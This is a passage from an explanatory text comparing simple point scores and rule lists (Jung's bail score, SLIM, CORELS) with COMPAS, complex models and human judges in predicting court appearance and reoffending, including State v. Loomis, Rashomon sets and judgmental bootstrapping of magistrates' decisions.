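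Jung and colleagues explain the good results by treating a simple score as the full regression's score plus random error. Let *γ* be the variance of that error divided by the variance of the full scores among people with the same outcome. If the full scores in each outcome group follow bell curves of equal width, then

AUC of the simple score = Φ( Φ⁻¹(AUC of the full score) / √(1 + *γ*) )

Here Φ gives the share of a standard bell curve that lies below a given point, and Φ⁻¹ is its inverse. Suppose the full score has an AUC of 0.90, so Φ⁻¹(0.90) is 1.28. If the error has half the variance of the scores, *γ* is 0.5, and dividing 1.28 by √1.5 gives 1.05. The simple score's AUC is then Φ(1.05), or about 0.85. In the 21 data sets, *γ* averaged only 0.22, which would lower an AUC of 0.90 to about 0.88. An error can lower the AUC only when it reverses the order of two people, and most pairs have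 scores too far apart for a small error to do that.

The derivation explains why a short score can perform about as well as a full regression. But it treats the full regression's scores as the truth, so it doesn't explain why either would be accurate. In the chess endgame, the regression itself performs poorly.

Ranking people well is also easier than giving each the right probability. On the public data sets, the probabilities from five-fact rules differed from those of the full regression by about six percentage points on average. A judge who reads that a score of 3 means a 20% risk should allow for an error of that size, and possibly a larger one if this defendant differs from past defendants.

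In *Psychological AI*, the psychologist Gigerenzer (2023) gives a different reason to expect simple rules to do well. He argues that complex models need a stable world and plenty of data, and that human behaviour is not stable. His main example is Google Flu Trends, which used people's internet searches to predict visits to the doctor for flu. Between 2007 and 2015 its weekly predictions were off by 20% on average, whereas repeating the latest week's figure would have been off by 9%.

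Bail may well be a similar case, since policing and court practice change. But Jung and colleagues built and tested their rules on randomly chosen cases from the same court and the same years. Complex models ought to have their best chance under such stable conditions, which makes the score's tie with the random forest more impressive. However, the result doesn't show how the score would do ten years later or in another city.

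### Estimating what would have happened

The two-factor score would release 79% of past defendants, compared with the 69% whom judges released. This share is easy to calculate, but selective labels make it much harder to estimate how many of the defendants released by the score would have failed to appear. Statisticians call this task offline policy evaluation, which means estimating the effects of one policy from records made under another.

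Jung and colleagues split their cases at random into three parts. They used one to build the rules. On another, they trained a regression that estimates each defendant's chance of missing court if released and if required to post bail. They then applied the score to the remaining third. Wherever the judge had done what the score recommends, they used what actually happened, and everywhere else they used the regression's estimate. They illustrate the method with five invented defendants:

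| Score recommends | Judge chose | Missed court? | Estimated risk if released | Estimated risk with bail | Value used |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Release | Release | No | 20% | 10% | 0 |
| Bail | Bail | Yes | 80% | 30% | 1 |
| Bail | Release | Yes | 90% | 70% | 0.7 |
| Release | Bail | No | 30% | 25% | 0.3 |
| Release | Release | No | 20% | 15% | 0 |

The estimated failure rate under the score is (0 + 1 + 0.7 + 0.3 + 0) / 5 = 0.4, or 40%. The third defendant missed court after the judge released him without bail. He might have turned up with bail, so the calculation uses the 70% estimate instead of 1. Estimates of this kind make up half of the total of 2.

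For the real cases, the estimated failure rate was 13.0% under the two-factor score and 13.3% under the judges. With the score, the court would require bail from about a third fewer people. Two other statistical methods gave similar results. Jung and colleagues also found that for nearly all of the 23 judges with at least 1,000 cases each, some statistical rule would have released more defendants and had fewer of them miss court.

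Much of the judges' error came from inconsistency. Some released more than 90% of defendants, while others released only half. Previous missed court dates also affected their decisions less than one would expect. Judges released young defendants who had missed two or more dates about as often as older defendants who had missed one.

Jung and colleagues overstate their result when they describe it as detaining a third fewer people, because 45% of the defendants who had to post bail eventually got out. The effect on the jail population depends on whether the defendants who avoid bail under the score are the ones who could not have paid it.

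The gain also depends on where the court sets the threshold for release. *Simple Rules for Complex Decisions* (Jung, Concannon and colleagues, 2017), an earlier version of the work, used a finer scale, with up to 10 points for each fact, and a looser threshold. Its rule would release 84% of defendants, with an estimated failure rate of 13.6%. The two scores lead to different decisions for only two groups: defendants aged 26 to 30 with one missed date, and those aged 31 to 50 with exactly two. The 33-year-old above is in the second group and would be released under the earlier version. Based on the two sets of estimates, releasing both groups would result in roughly one more person missing court for every eight more released.

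### Facts that only the judge saw

All these estimates assume that defendants with the same recorded facts are alike, whether or not the judge released them. This is probably false, because a judge who meets a defendant may notice that he seems unreliable and set bail for that reason. The regression is then fitted mainly to the more reliable people with the same record, and its risk estimates for the others are too low.

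In theory, this could make a score rank defendants in the wrong order. Jung, Feller and colleagues (2018), in *Algorithmic Decision Making in the Presence of Unmeasured Confounding*, imagine a court whose records contain only the defendant's age, while the judge also sees whether the defendant is a man or a woman. Suppose, using invented numbers, that 40% of young men would miss court if released, compared with 10% of young women and 15% of older people. If half of the young defendants are men, 25% of young defendants would miss court, a higher rate than for older people. But the judge sets bail for all the young men and releases everyone else. The only young people released are women, who miss court 10% of the time, so the data make the young look safer than the old. Following a score built on these records would mean releasing young men and setting bail for older people.

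The two-factor score could have the same weakness, because its points are based only on defendants whom judges released. But such a complete reversal seems unlikely in practice. For example, if hidden facts make everyone's risk look too low by the same proportion, the ranking doesn't change, and the same defendants make up the riskiest tenth.

Jung and colleagues checked the bail estimate in two ways, first by repeating it separately for each judge's cases. The estimate relied more on the regression for judges who often disagreed with the score, so important hidden facts should have made the results vary with the amount of disagreement. But the estimated failure rate stayed at about 12% to 14%, even for judges who agreed with the score in nearly 80% of cases, where the estimate was based mostly on real outcomes. This comparison works only if the judges saw similar defendants. The court did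 not assign cases perfectly at random, but Jung and colleagues say the mix of defendants was similar in practice.

For the other check, they supposed that each defendant either has or lacks some hidden quality, such as seeming sympathetic. The quality doubles the odds that the judge releases the defendant, and it may double or halve the odds of missing court. Doubling the odds is a large effect, since it turns a 15% risk into 26%. They varied the share of defendants with the quality from 10% to 90% and recalculated each rule's failure rate. The estimate typically moved by about half a percentage point, or by about one point when the quality could triple the odds.

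Both figures are larger than the 0.3-point reduction in missed court dates that the score was supposed to produce. The records therefore support the claim that the court could raise its release rate by about ten percentage points with roughly the same failure rate, but they are too weak to show that the failure rate would fall.

The check with the hidden quality later turned out to be unreliable. Jung, Shroff and colleagues (2020), in *Bayesian Sensitivity Analysis for Offline Policy Evaluation*, created artificial cases in which they knew the outcome of either decision. When they hid some of the facts and ran the older check, the true failure rate often fell outside its range. Their replacement lets the influence of hidden facts vary with the defendant's apparent risk, and its ranges contained the true rates. Using it on the real bail cases, they still found rules that would release more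 people and have fewer of them miss court. Those rules used all the recorded facts, but the two-factor score had performed so similarly that the finding probably holds for it too. The ranges were wider for rules that differed more from what judges already did, so there would be much less evidence for a proposal to release nearly everyone than for one to release 79%.

The economists Rambachan and Ludwig (2024), in *Empirical Analysis of Prediction Mistakes in New York City Pretrial Data*, asked whether any private information could justify the decisions that judges in New York City made between 2008 and 2013. Cases there were assigned to judges more or less at random, so researchers can use a lenient judge's record to put an upper limit on how many of the people a strict judge held would have missed court. Suppose a lenient judge releases 90 of 100 similar defendants, and 15 of them miss court.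 Even if the other ten would all have missed it too, the total would be at most 25 of the 100. If a strict judge releases 70 of another 100 such defendants and eight miss court, at most 17 of the 30 people held would have missed it.

With limits like these, Rambachan and Ludwig could compare groups of defendants who differ in predicted risk. A judge has made a systematic mistake if released people in one group miss court more often than held people in another group could have. They compared only defendants of the same race and broad age group, so that other aims, such as deliberate leniency to the young, would not count as mistakes. At least 20% of the 25 busiest judges still failed the test. The other judges may have made mistakes too, since the test detects only decisions that no private information could explain.

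The judges who failed treated safe and risky defendants too similarly. Their clearest mistakes all involved defendants in the lowest or highest fifth of predicted risk. A score might therefore help most with defendants whose predicted risk is clearly low or clearly high, though one might expect judges to need more help with borderline cases.

Some of what judges notice may also not help predict what a defendant will do. New York's previous bail score included a question about whether the defendant expected anyone to come to the hearing. According to Ramey, the analysts who built its replacement found that the answer had no predictive value.

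### What the simulation leaves out

No judge has used the score; the 79% and 13.0% come from a simulation in which every judge always follows it. In Rambachan and Ludwig's similar comparison for New York, a statistical rule did better than the judges who made systematic mistakes, under most assumptions about how much harm needless detention does. But Rambachan and Ludwig call full compliance a "thought exercise", since judges would keep the final say.

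If judges followed the two-factor score in a random half of the cases where they would otherwise have decided differently, the release rate would rise by about five percentage points instead of ten. Real overrides are not random. A judge who knows that a defendant has a one-way plane ticket can improve on the score, but a judge who overrides it whenever it recommends release could eliminate the gain. Jung and colleagues warn that overrides can reduce accuracy and that judges may apply recommendations inconsistently.

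The simulation also counts only one kind of harm, which is failure to appear in court. Judges in this jurisdiction may legally consider only the risk of flight, but Jung and colleagues acknowledge that judges may think about public safety anyway. A judge who set bail for someone who seemed dangerous but was likely to come to court would look mistaken in this analysis. The outcome measure is also crude, because a defendant who misses one hearing and attends all the others counts the same as one who disappears.

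New York's 25-point score, which judges did see, also predicts only whether people will come to court. Ramey describes a man charged with choking his former girlfriend. His lawyer pointed out to the judge that he had scored 25 out of 25. The man had a working phone number and had lived in the same place for four decades. His conviction for assaulting the same woman did not affect the score because it was more than a dozen years old. The judge released him without bail, he came back to court as the score predicted, and the case was dismissed. The score would not have helped a judge assess the risk to the woman.

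Using a score can also change the facts that go into it. In Brooklyn, Ramey watched an interviewer gently persuade a reluctant defendant to give a phone number because it would improve his score. Age and missed court dates come from records, so nobody can change them by persuasion. But the simulation assumes that the same kinds of people would keep coming before the court, and a new bail policy might change whom the police arrest or what prosecutors charge.

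Early data from New York showed that people with higher scores returned to court more often, but this is evidence only that the score predicts well. To find out whether a score improves judges' decisions, a court has to provide it in some cases and withhold it in others, as researchers did with a different score in Dane County, Wisconsin.

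## Point scores against COMPAS in predicting reoffending

Sentencing judges and parole boards usually need to predict whether someone will commit another crime. To help with this, many American courts use COMPAS (Correctional Offender Management Profiling for Alternative Sanctions), a commercial score whose weights are secret. Its maker, Northpointe, now trades as Equivant.

Rudin, Wang and Coker (2018), in *The age of secrecy and unfairness in recidivism prediction*, describe as much of COMPAS as outsiders can see. A questionnaire supplies 137 facts about the defendant, ranging from past arrests to how hard it is for the person to find a well-paid job. Software combines them into subscales, such as "history of violence", and then combines the subscales and two ages into a raw score. The company's documentation gives this form for the risk of a new violent crime:

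raw score = −*w*₁ × age − *w*₂ × age at first arrest + *w*₃ × history of violence + *w*₄ × vocational and educational problems + *w*₅ × history of noncompliance

The company that makes COMPAS does not publish the weights behind the raw score, or how the answers make up each subscale. The software compares the raw score with those of a local population and reports a number from 1 to 10. Rudin points out that COMPAS is a black box only because the company keeps the formula secret. Even if the company released it, working through 137 answers by hand would be tedious.

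### State v. Loomis

Prosecutors in La Crosse, Wisconsin, charged Eric Loomis in 2013 over a drive-by shooting. He said he had driven the car only afterwards. MPR News' *Wisconsin Supreme Court allows offender risk test that considers gender* (2016) reports that he pleaded no contest to stealing a car and guilty to fleeing an officer. The judge sentenced him to six years in prison and, according to ProPublica, said that COMPAS had identified him as a high risk to the community. Loomis argued that the use of COMPAS violated his right to due process, because he could not challenge its secret formula and because the formula took his sex into account.

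In *State of Wisconsin v. Eric L. Loomis* (2016), the Wisconsin Supreme Court upheld the sentence. ABA Journal's *Judges can consider predictive data on risk of reoffending in limited circumstances* gives the main reason, which is that the judge had also relied on other, independent factors. The court allowed judges to consider a COMPAS score alongside other information, but not to use it to decide whether to imprison someone or for how long. They must also explain what else supports the sentence. Any pre-sentence report with a COMPAS score has to warn the judge that:

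- the company keeps the weights and the calculation secret;
- the score identifies high-risk groups, not high-risk individuals;
- some studies suggest that it rates too many minority offenders as high-risk;
- nobody has checked it against outcomes in Wisconsin;
- its developers intended it for decisions by prison and probation staff, not for sentencing.

In *State v. Eric L. Loomis*, Abrahamson agreed with the other justices but added that judges who consider a score should put their reasoning about it on the record.

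The ruling makes COMPAS a source of information instead of a recommendation. The warnings give the judge reasons to distrust a score of 8 out of 10, but no way to work out whether 5 or 9 would be more accurate. The requirement for independent reasons is also easy to meet, since a judge can nearly always cite the offence and the defendant's record, even if the score changed the decision.

Secrecy can also hide mistakes in the formula. If the documentation is right, the lowest scores at each age should form a straight line when plotted, because they belong to people on their first arrest with nothing else to raise their score. In records from Broward County, Florida, Rudin and colleagues found a curve. Each extra year lowers the minimum score for general reoffending by about 0.056 up to the age of 33, but by only 0.021 after 50. ProPublica had used the same records to argue that COMPAS was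 biased against black defendants, relying partly on a regression that assumed a straight line. Black defendants in the county are younger on average, so a mistake about age can look like an effect of race. Rudin and colleagues cannot confirm their reconstruction either, because only the company knows the formula.

Typing errors are more likely with longer questionnaires. If staff enter 1% of the answers wrongly, as Rudin supposes, the chance of at least one mistake is about 73% with 130 answers (1 − 0.99¹³⁰) and 3% with three. Short scores can still contain errors, and Rudin and colleagues mention one in a transparent score that led to the release of someone who committed a murder while on bail.

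### Scores built by optimisation

SLIM (Supersparse Linear Integer Model), the program that Jung and colleagues compared with select, regress and round, looks for the whole-number score that makes the fewest mistakes on past cases. It predicts reoffending when a person's points exceed a threshold, and it minimises

(1/*N*) Σᵢ 1[*y*ᵢ ≠ *ŷ*ᵢ] + *C* Σⱼ 1[*λ*ⱼ ≠ 0]

Here *N* is the number of past cases, *y*ᵢ is what person *i* did, *ŷ*ᵢ is the prediction, and *λ*ⱼ is the number of points for fact *j*. The expression 1[…] equals 1 if the bracketed statement is true and 0 otherwise. The first part is the share of wrong predictions, and the second is a penalty of *C* for every fact the score uses. A further term, too small to affect accuracy, favours points of 1 and 1 over 2 and 2 when both give the same decisions.

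If *C* is 0.01, adding a fact is worthwhile only if it reduces the error rate by more than one percentage point. Suppose the best three-fact score is wrong in 34% of cases and the best four-fact score in 33.5%. With the penalty of 0.01 per fact, their totals are 0.34 + 0.03 = 0.37 and 0.335 + 0.04 = 0.375, so the three-fact score is better. A developer can also weight false positives and false negatives differently, for example to protect low-risk people from long sentences.

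Zeng, Ustun and Rudin (2015), in *Interpretable Classification Models for Recidivism Prediction*, used SLIM on the records of 33,796 prisoners released in 15 American states in 1994. They had 48 yes-or-no facts about each person, allowed at most eight in a score, and limited the points to whole numbers from −10 to 10. These limits still allow about ten billion billion eight-fact scores. The software cannot try them all, so it calculates the best result that any score in a group could achieve and discards the whole group if it has already found a better score.

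This is their score for predicting an arrest for any crime within three years of release:

| Fact | Points |
|---|---|
| Aged 18–24 at release | 2 |
| Five or more earlier arrests | 2 |
| Any earlier arrest for a misdemeanour (a minor crime) | 1 |
| No earlier arrests | −1 |
| Aged 40 or over at release | −1 |

The score predicts an arrest if the total is more than 1. A 45-year-old man with six earlier arrests, one of them for a misdemeanour, gets 2 + 1 − 1 = 2, so the score predicts another arrest. If all six arrests had been for serious crimes, he would get 1, and the score would predict no further arrest.

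Surprisingly, minor arrests were associated with a higher rate of rearrest in these records. The whole table reduces to an even shorter rule, which predicts an arrest for people aged 18 to 24 with any earlier arrest, for those aged 25 to 39 with at least five, and for those aged 40 and over with at least five including a misdemeanour.

Zeng and colleagues tested the score on one-third of the records, which they had set aside for that purpose. It correctly flagged 76.6% of the people whom police rearrested and wrongly flagged 44.5% of the others. Police rearrested 59% of all the prisoners, so the score would flag about 63 out of every 100, and 18 of those 63 would be false positives.

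### Rule lists with a certificate

SLIM often runs out of time before proving that its answer is the best. *Learning Certifiably Optimal Rule Lists for Categorical Data* (Angelino, Larus-Stone and colleagues, 2017) presents CORELS, a program that usually completes this proof for rule lists. CORELS minimises the error rate plus a penalty for each if–then statement.

The proof relies on the fact that later statements cannot undo an earlier one. Suppose the best list so far has a total of 0.35, and each statement adds 0.005 to a list's total. If the first two statements of another list already misclassify 35% of the people in the data, every list that begins with them must have a total of at least 0.36. CORELS can then discard all of those lists without checking each one.

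On the Broward County data, CORELS had 122 possible conditions. There are about 25 billion ways to put five of them in order, but CORELS needed only about 26 million evaluations. It found the best list in about a second and took about a minute to prove that no other list was better. The proof covers only lists built from those conditions, with the chosen penalty on list length, on those past cases. Another kind of model could still be better, and a different list could be best for new defendants.

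One of the lists it found predicts whether prosecutors will charge a person with a new crime within two years:

1. If the person is a man aged 18 to 20, predict a new charge.
2. Otherwise, if the person is 21 or 22 and has two or three earlier offences, predict a new charge.
3. Otherwise, if the person has more than three earlier offences, predict a new charge.
4. Otherwise, predict no new charge.

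A 22-year-old woman with two earlier offences matches the second line but not the first, so the list predicts a new charge. A year later, with the same record, she would match none of the first three lines.

### How much accuracy the short rules lose

Angelino and colleagues tested lists like this one on 6,907 people in Broward County who had COMPAS scores. They divided the data into ten parts and tested each part with a list built from the other nine. The lists were right 66.5% of the time and COMPAS 66.0%, counting a COMPAS score of 5 or more as a prediction of reoffending. Random forests, logistic regression and six other methods showed no statistically significant improvement.

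The comparison is slightly unfair to COMPAS. Converting its ten-point scale to yes or no discards information, and the lists were built from data on people in the same county, whereas COMPAS is a general product. Still, a customer might expect a tool that uses 137 facts to predict better than one that uses three. None of these methods is impressively accurate. Since 46% of the people reoffended, predicting that nobody would reoffend is right 54% of the time.

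The short lists also have much the same racial pattern as COMPAS. Both wrongly flag black defendants more often than white ones, and both miss white reoffenders more often than black ones. Angelino and colleagues explain this by noting that black defendants in the data were younger and had 4.4 past crimes on average, compared with 2.6 for white defendants. Publishing a rule makes the source of the disparity easier to find but does not remove the disparity. If police watch some neighbourhoods more closely than others, recorded past crimes partly reflect where the police were.

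Zeng and colleagues compared SLIM with complex methods on six outcomes. The figures here are AUCs for released prisoners whose data were not used to build the models. Ridge regression is a version of ordinary regression that keeps all 48 facts, and boosted trees add up many small decision trees, each correcting the ones before it.

| New arrest for | Share arrested | SLIM | Ridge regression | Boosted trees | Random forest |
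|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Any crime | 59.0% | 0.72 | 0.73 | 0.73 | 0.73 |
| Drugs | 20.0% | 0.74 | 0.74 | 0.75 | 0.75 |
| General violence | 19.1% | 0.71 | 0.72 | 0.72 | 0.71 |
| Domestic violence | 3.5% | 0.76 | 0.77 | 0.78 | 0.64 |
| Sexual violence | 3.0% | 0.70 | 0.72 | 0.70 | 0.54 |
| Murder or manslaughter | 0.7% | 0.62 | 0.68 | 0.70 | 0.50 |

SLIM is within 0.02 of the best method in every row except the last, murder and manslaughter, where boosted trees do clearly better. However, the test data contained only about 80 people arrested for those crimes. Most of the gain seems to come from using more facts, because ridge regression reaches 0.68 by only adding them up.

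Newer work from Spain has a similar result. Since 2009, prisons in Catalonia have used RisCanvi, a tool that feeds 43 facts into a logistic regression. Singh and Castillo (2026), in *Model Multiplicity and Predictive Arbitrariness in Recidivism Risk Assessment*, worked with researchers at the Catalan justice department to turn the legal definition of reoffending into a program, which they used to label about 17,500 releases. They defined reoffending as a return to prison under a new sentence within five years, which depends less on policing than an arrest does. They allowed SLIM only positive points and coded every fact so that a higher value means more risk. As a result, progress in rehabilitation can never raise a prisoner's score.

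The models were tested on 1,881 people released in 2019, of whom 29% reoffended. Balanced accuracy is the average of sensitivity and specificity, so guessing gives 50%.

| Model | Balanced accuracy | Reoffenders missed | Others wrongly flagged |
|---|---|---|---|
| RisCanvi, as now used | 55.3% | 84.3% | 5.2% |
| SLIM | 70.0% | 17.0% | 43.0% |
| Boosted trees | 70.7% | 12.1% | 46.6% |

An outside audit had recommended replacing RisCanvi with boosted trees. Singh and Castillo's result undermines that advice, since SLIM did nearly as well as boosted trees. The gap between SLIM and RisCanvi is harder to judge because RisCanvi flags very few people, and a lower threshold would probably have narrowed the gap. RisCanvi has higher plain accuracy, at 71.5% against SLIM's 64.6%, but only because most people do not reoffend.

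### Rudin's case against black boxes

Rudin argues that courts and hospitals don't need black boxes for high-stakes decisions. When the data are a table of meaningful facts, such as age and past arrests, complex and simple methods usually perform about equally well. Being able to understand the model can also improve accuracy. When Rudin's team predicted failures in New York's electricity grid, the choice of algorithm changed performance by at most 1%. Understanding the models helped the team find faults in the data, and fixing those faults made a bigger difference than the choice of algorithm.

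COMPAS scores don't depend on how serious the current crime is, and Rudin suspects that many judges don't know this. A judge who assumes the score already reflects the crime's seriousness may fail to consider it. The two-factor bail score also leaves out the charge, but judges can see which two factors it uses.

Rudin therefore suggests that governments ban black boxes from certain high-stakes decisions wherever a transparent model performs as well. A weaker version would only require organisations that introduce a black box to report how accurate a transparent alternative is. Under the stronger rule, the Broward County figures would be strong evidence against using COMPAS.

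Rudin argues that if many very different models fit the data about equally well, at least one of them is probably simple. All the models of a given kind that fit about equally well form the Rashomon set, named after a 1950 film in which several people give believable but conflicting accounts of the same crime. If *L* is the error rate of the best model, the set contains every model with an error rate of at most *L* + *ε*, where *ε* is a small margin such as 1%.

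The argument seems to fit reoffending, because much of what decides whether someone reoffends, such as finding a job or meeting an old friend, happens after the prediction. Fine distinctions between people therefore add little accuracy, and many crude rules predict about as well as any other. But the argument only makes a simple rule likely, and a large set of equally accurate rules may not contain one that fits on a card. Rudin also defines transparency broadly. One example is a neural network that identifies birds by comparing parts of a photograph with typical heads and feathers, which nobody could apply by hand.

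A large Rashomon set creates a problem because someone has to choose one score from it. Singh and Castillo collected 78 SLIM scores that performed nearly as well as the best one they had found. Any two of them agreed about a random prisoner 91% of the time. But for about 30% of prisoners, at least one score disagreed with the rest, so whether these prisoners count as high-risk depends on which score the prison service adopts.

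Singh and Castillo propose giving each prisoner the lowest risk that any of the 78 scores assigns. This cut the share of people wrongly flagged from 43.0% to 27.8%, but raised the share of reoffenders missed from 17.0% to 31.1%. The method is also less simple, since staff would need a computer to run 78 scores for each prisoner.

Another option is to choose among the near-best SLIM scores with some other aim in mind. *Fairness and Sparsity within Rashomon sets* (2025) describes a way to search them for those that use fewer facts or treat groups more equally. How equally a score treats groups may change on new data, though. In Singh and Castillo's 2019 test, SLIM's false positive rate differed by at most 2.5 percentage points between groups defined by age, sex and nationality, compared with 11.4 points for boosted trees. On the earlier releases used to build the models, SLIM had the larger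 gap, at 30.1 points compared with 17.8.

### What simplicity can cost

The results for murder and manslaughter, and the small but consistent advantage of random forests in Jung and colleagues' 21 data sets, show that complexity sometimes improves accuracy. In *Simplicity Creates Inequity*, Kleinberg and Mullainathan (2018) argue that simplicity can also be unfair. They call a rule simple if it ignores some of the facts and gives everyone who matches on the rest the same score, the group's average.

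Suppose 100 applicants to a college have the same test result. Fifty come from well-funded schools, and 30 of those write strong essays. The other 50 come from poor schools, and 10 of those write strong essays. Only applicants with strong essays will do well. If the college keeps its formula simple by not reading essays, all 100 rank equally. If it then moved the 10 strong writers from poor schools to the front, it would admit better students, and more of them would come from poor schools.

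Kleinberg and Mullainathan prove that an improvement of this kind is always possible when a simple rule lumps together people of different ability and one group is at a disadvantage. They also prove that simplification creates a reason to discriminate. When the college reads essays, knowing an applicant's school doesn't improve its predictions. Once it ignores the essays, an applicant from a well-funded school has a 60% chance of doing well and one from a poor school 20%, so the college can raise its average by preferring applicants from well-funded schools.

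Something similar may have happened in hiring. Some American cities and states stopped employers from asking about criminal records, hoping to help applicants who had them. In a field experiment, Agan and Starr found that the racial gap in calls from employers then grew. One interpretation is that employers who could no longer see records used race to guess who had one.

The proof is a good reason to ask what a short score leaves out, but a weak reason to buy COMPAS. The proof assumes that the true relation between the facts and the outcome is known, whereas a court must estimate it from limited and noisy records. The improved rule may also be only slightly longer than the original. In Broward County, COMPAS produced almost the same racial pattern as a rule that used only three facts.

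Crude age categories can produce harsh predictions. *Responsiveness Verification* (2025) describes a score from the Pennsylvania Sentencing Commission that predicts reoffending for every male defendant under 21, even one with no criminal history. The commission had designed the score for experts to scrutinise, and outsiders audited it periodically, but ordinary audits rarely reveal flaws of this kind. The first line of the CORELS list above makes the same prediction for every man aged 18 to 20.

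In that case the court could avoid the problem with little loss of accuracy. When Angelino and colleagues restricted CORELS to age and past offences, it produced a rule that predicts a new charge for anyone with more than three earlier offences and for anyone under 25 with two or three. The rule was again about as accurate as COMPAS, and it doesn't predict reoffending for anyone with a clean record.

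### Lay people against COMPAS

If predicting reoffending depends mostly on age and past record, untrained people might do it as well as COMPAS. Julia Dressel and Hany Farid tested this in 2018 with 400 people recruited online. Each read 50 short descriptions of defendants from Broward County, which gave the person's sex, age, current charge, and number of adult and juvenile offences. After each yes-or-no prediction, participants learned whether they had been right. They were right 62% of the time on average, against 65% for COMPAS.

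Lin, Jung and colleagues (2020), in *The limits of human predictions of recidivism*, suspected that the set-up had helped the participants. Judges rarely find out quickly whether a prediction was right, and they see far more than five facts. Lin and colleagues ran new experiments with 645 people, who each judged 50 defendants on a scale of probabilities. Some participants received feedback after each answer and others did not, at random. These are the shares of correct answers on the Broward County data:

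| Outcome | Share with the outcome | People with feedback | People without feedback | COMPAS | Logistic regression |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Any new arrest | 48% | 64% | 62% | 65% | 68% |
| New arrest for violence | 11% | 83% | 60% | 89% | 89% |

Removing feedback made little difference on the question that Dressel and Farid had asked, but it mattered much more for violent crime. Participants knew from repeated reminders in the instructions that only 11% of the defendants had been arrested for violence, but they still predicted it far too often. Feedback reduced this error. The tools' 89% accuracy is the same as that of predicting that nobody will be arrested for violence.

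Ranking is therefore a better test. Lin and colleagues used records from two other states, where staff had assessed people with the Level of Service Inventory–Revised (LSI-R), a longer questionnaire. Some participants saw only the original five facts, while others saw ten more, about work, education, drinking and other matters. No one in this comparison received feedback. Participants who saw only five facts ranked defendants about as well as the statistical tools did.

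When participants were given 15 facts about each person, they predicted reoffending less well than either the LSI-R or a regression using the same facts. In a south-western state where 9% of people returned to prison, the half whom participants considered riskiest included 58% of those who returned, compared with 50% by chance. The riskiest half included 74% by LSI-R score and 80% by the regression. In a midwestern state with a 29% rearrest rate, the figures were 57% for participants, 62% for the LSI-R and 66% for the regression.

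The extra facts improved the regression's ranking but improved the participants' ranking little, if at all, even though all ten were relevant to the risk. A judge's file also contains irrelevant and contradictory material, such as the lawyers' arguments and the defendant's manner in court. Dressel and Farid's participants didn't have to sort through such material because the researchers had already picked out five useful facts for them, which is much of what a checklist does.

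## Rules recovered from magistrates' decisions in Harris County

Jung and colleagues built their bail score from what defendants did after judges released them. A developer can instead build a rule from the expert's decisions, then use it to replace or advise the expert. Psychologists call this judgmental bootstrapping. *Slitting the Decision Maker's Throat with Occam's Razor* (Dawes, 1972) contrasts bootstrapping models with actuarial ones, which developers fit to outcomes. Bootstrapping doesn't use outcomes, so selective labels don't affect it, but the rule reproduces the expert's bad habits along with the good ones.

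### Models that beat the experts they copy

The idea goes back to 1923, when Henry Wallace, later vice-president of the United States, suggested using weighted sums to find out what corn judges had in mind. Goldberg (1970), in *Man Versus Model of Man*, tested whether such a model could be more accurate than the person it copies. Twenty-nine clinical psychologists had rated 861 psychiatric patients from least to most psychotic, using 11 scores from a personality questionnaire. For each psychologist, Goldberg fitted a regression that predicted their ratings, without using the patients' real diagnoses. He then checked both the psychologist and the model against those diagnoses. The model was more accurate than the psychologist for 25 of the 29. When Goldberg built the models from a tenth of the cases and tested them on the rest, 72% were still more accurate than the psychologists they copied.

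An equation separates the sources of a psychologist's accuracy:

*r* = *G* × *R*ₑ × *R*ₛ + *C* × √(1 − *R*ₑ²) × √(1 − *R*ₛ²)

*r* is the correlation between the psychologist's ratings and the diagnoses. *R*ₑ measures how well the best weighted sum predicts the diagnoses, *R*ₛ measures how well a weighted sum predicts the psychologist's ratings, and *G* measures how closely those two sums agree. *C* is positive if the psychologist tends to depart from his or her own formula in the right direction. The model always follows the formula, so its accuracy is *G* × *R*ₑ.

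For the typical psychologist, *G* was 0.68 and *R*ₑ was 0.46, which gives the model a correlation of 0.31. *R*ₛ was 0.77, and this inconsistency lowered the psychologist's correlation by about 0.07. Departures from the model in the right direction raised it by about 0.05. The psychologists' exceptions therefore contained some insight, but not enough to make up for their inconsistency when tired or distracted.

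Most of the model's advantage seems to come from its consistency. In all five data sets that Dawes reported in 1979, models of the judges beat the average judge, and equal weights beat the models. The model of the Oregon admissions committee, for example, correlated .25 with later faculty ratings, about half as well as equal weights did. A developer mainly needs the expert to identify which facts matter and in which direction.

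Dawes knew of one published exception. In 1976, Libby asked 43 loan officers which of 60 firms would go bankrupt. The officers were right 74% of the time on average, and models of their judgements were right 72% of the time. After Goldberg rescaled the financial figures, some of which were badly skewed, 72% of the models beat the officers they were based on. The ratio of assets to liabilities alone was right 80% of the time, more often than the officers or the models.

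*The Success of Linear Bootstrapping Models* (Kaufmann and Wittmann, 2016) pooled 35 studies and found that models of people's judgements were, on average, more accurate than the people themselves. The advantage was larger when the outcome was objective, and there was no clear difference between experts and novices. In a few studies the people were more accurate. For example, clinicians who estimated patients' IQ from inkblot tests beat the models of their own judgements by 0.14 to 0.17.

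Bail decisions show that an accurate model of an expert can be a bad rule. *Bailing and jailing the fast and frugal way* (Dhami, 2001) studied English magistrates' decisions on both invented and real cases. Dhami's *Psychological Models of Professional Decision Making* then compared two models of the decisions in two courts, and a simple rule predicted them better than a complex model based on due process. The magistrates were "passing the buck" by relying on what the police, the prosecution and the previous bench had decided. A magistrate who followed the simple rule would also rely on those decisions, which were not significantly related to the facts of the case.

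### A decision tree for each magistrate

Harris County, Texas, which includes Houston, used to set bail for misdemeanours from a fixed schedule. The amount started at $500 and rose in $500 steps with the charges and the defendant's record. Magistrates nearly always followed the schedule, in hearings that typically lasted a minute or two. In 2019 the county settled a federal lawsuit over this system, and it now releases most people arrested for misdemeanours without a hearing.

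The others, such as people accused of domestic violence or of a new offence while awaiting trial, go before a magistrate. The magistrate can grant a personal bond, which is a promise to return, or require a secured bond, which means paying money first. To require money, the magistrate must find clear and convincing evidence of danger or a risk of flight, and give reasons.

In *Do Judges Behave Like Algorithms?*, Manchanda, Chen and colleagues asked whether magistrates who have this freedom still follow simple rules. They used 22,361 cases from 2020 to early 2025, involving 21 magistrates identified only by number. The magistrates refused a personal bond in 82.5% of cases.

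For each magistrate, a program looked for the decision tree that best reproduced the rulings, with at most five questions on any path and a small penalty for each extra ending. It gave the two kinds of ruling equal weight overall, so a tree could not do well by always predicting a refusal. This invented example uses facts that mattered in the real models of Judge 4:

1. Do the immigration authorities have a hold on the defendant? If so, grant a personal bond. If not, go to question 2.
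2. Is the defendant 24 or younger? If so, go to question 3. If not, go to question 4.
3. Does the defendant have more than one earlier warrant? If so, require money. If not, grant a personal bond.
4. Did this arrest follow the loss of an earlier bond? If so, require money. If not, grant a personal bond.

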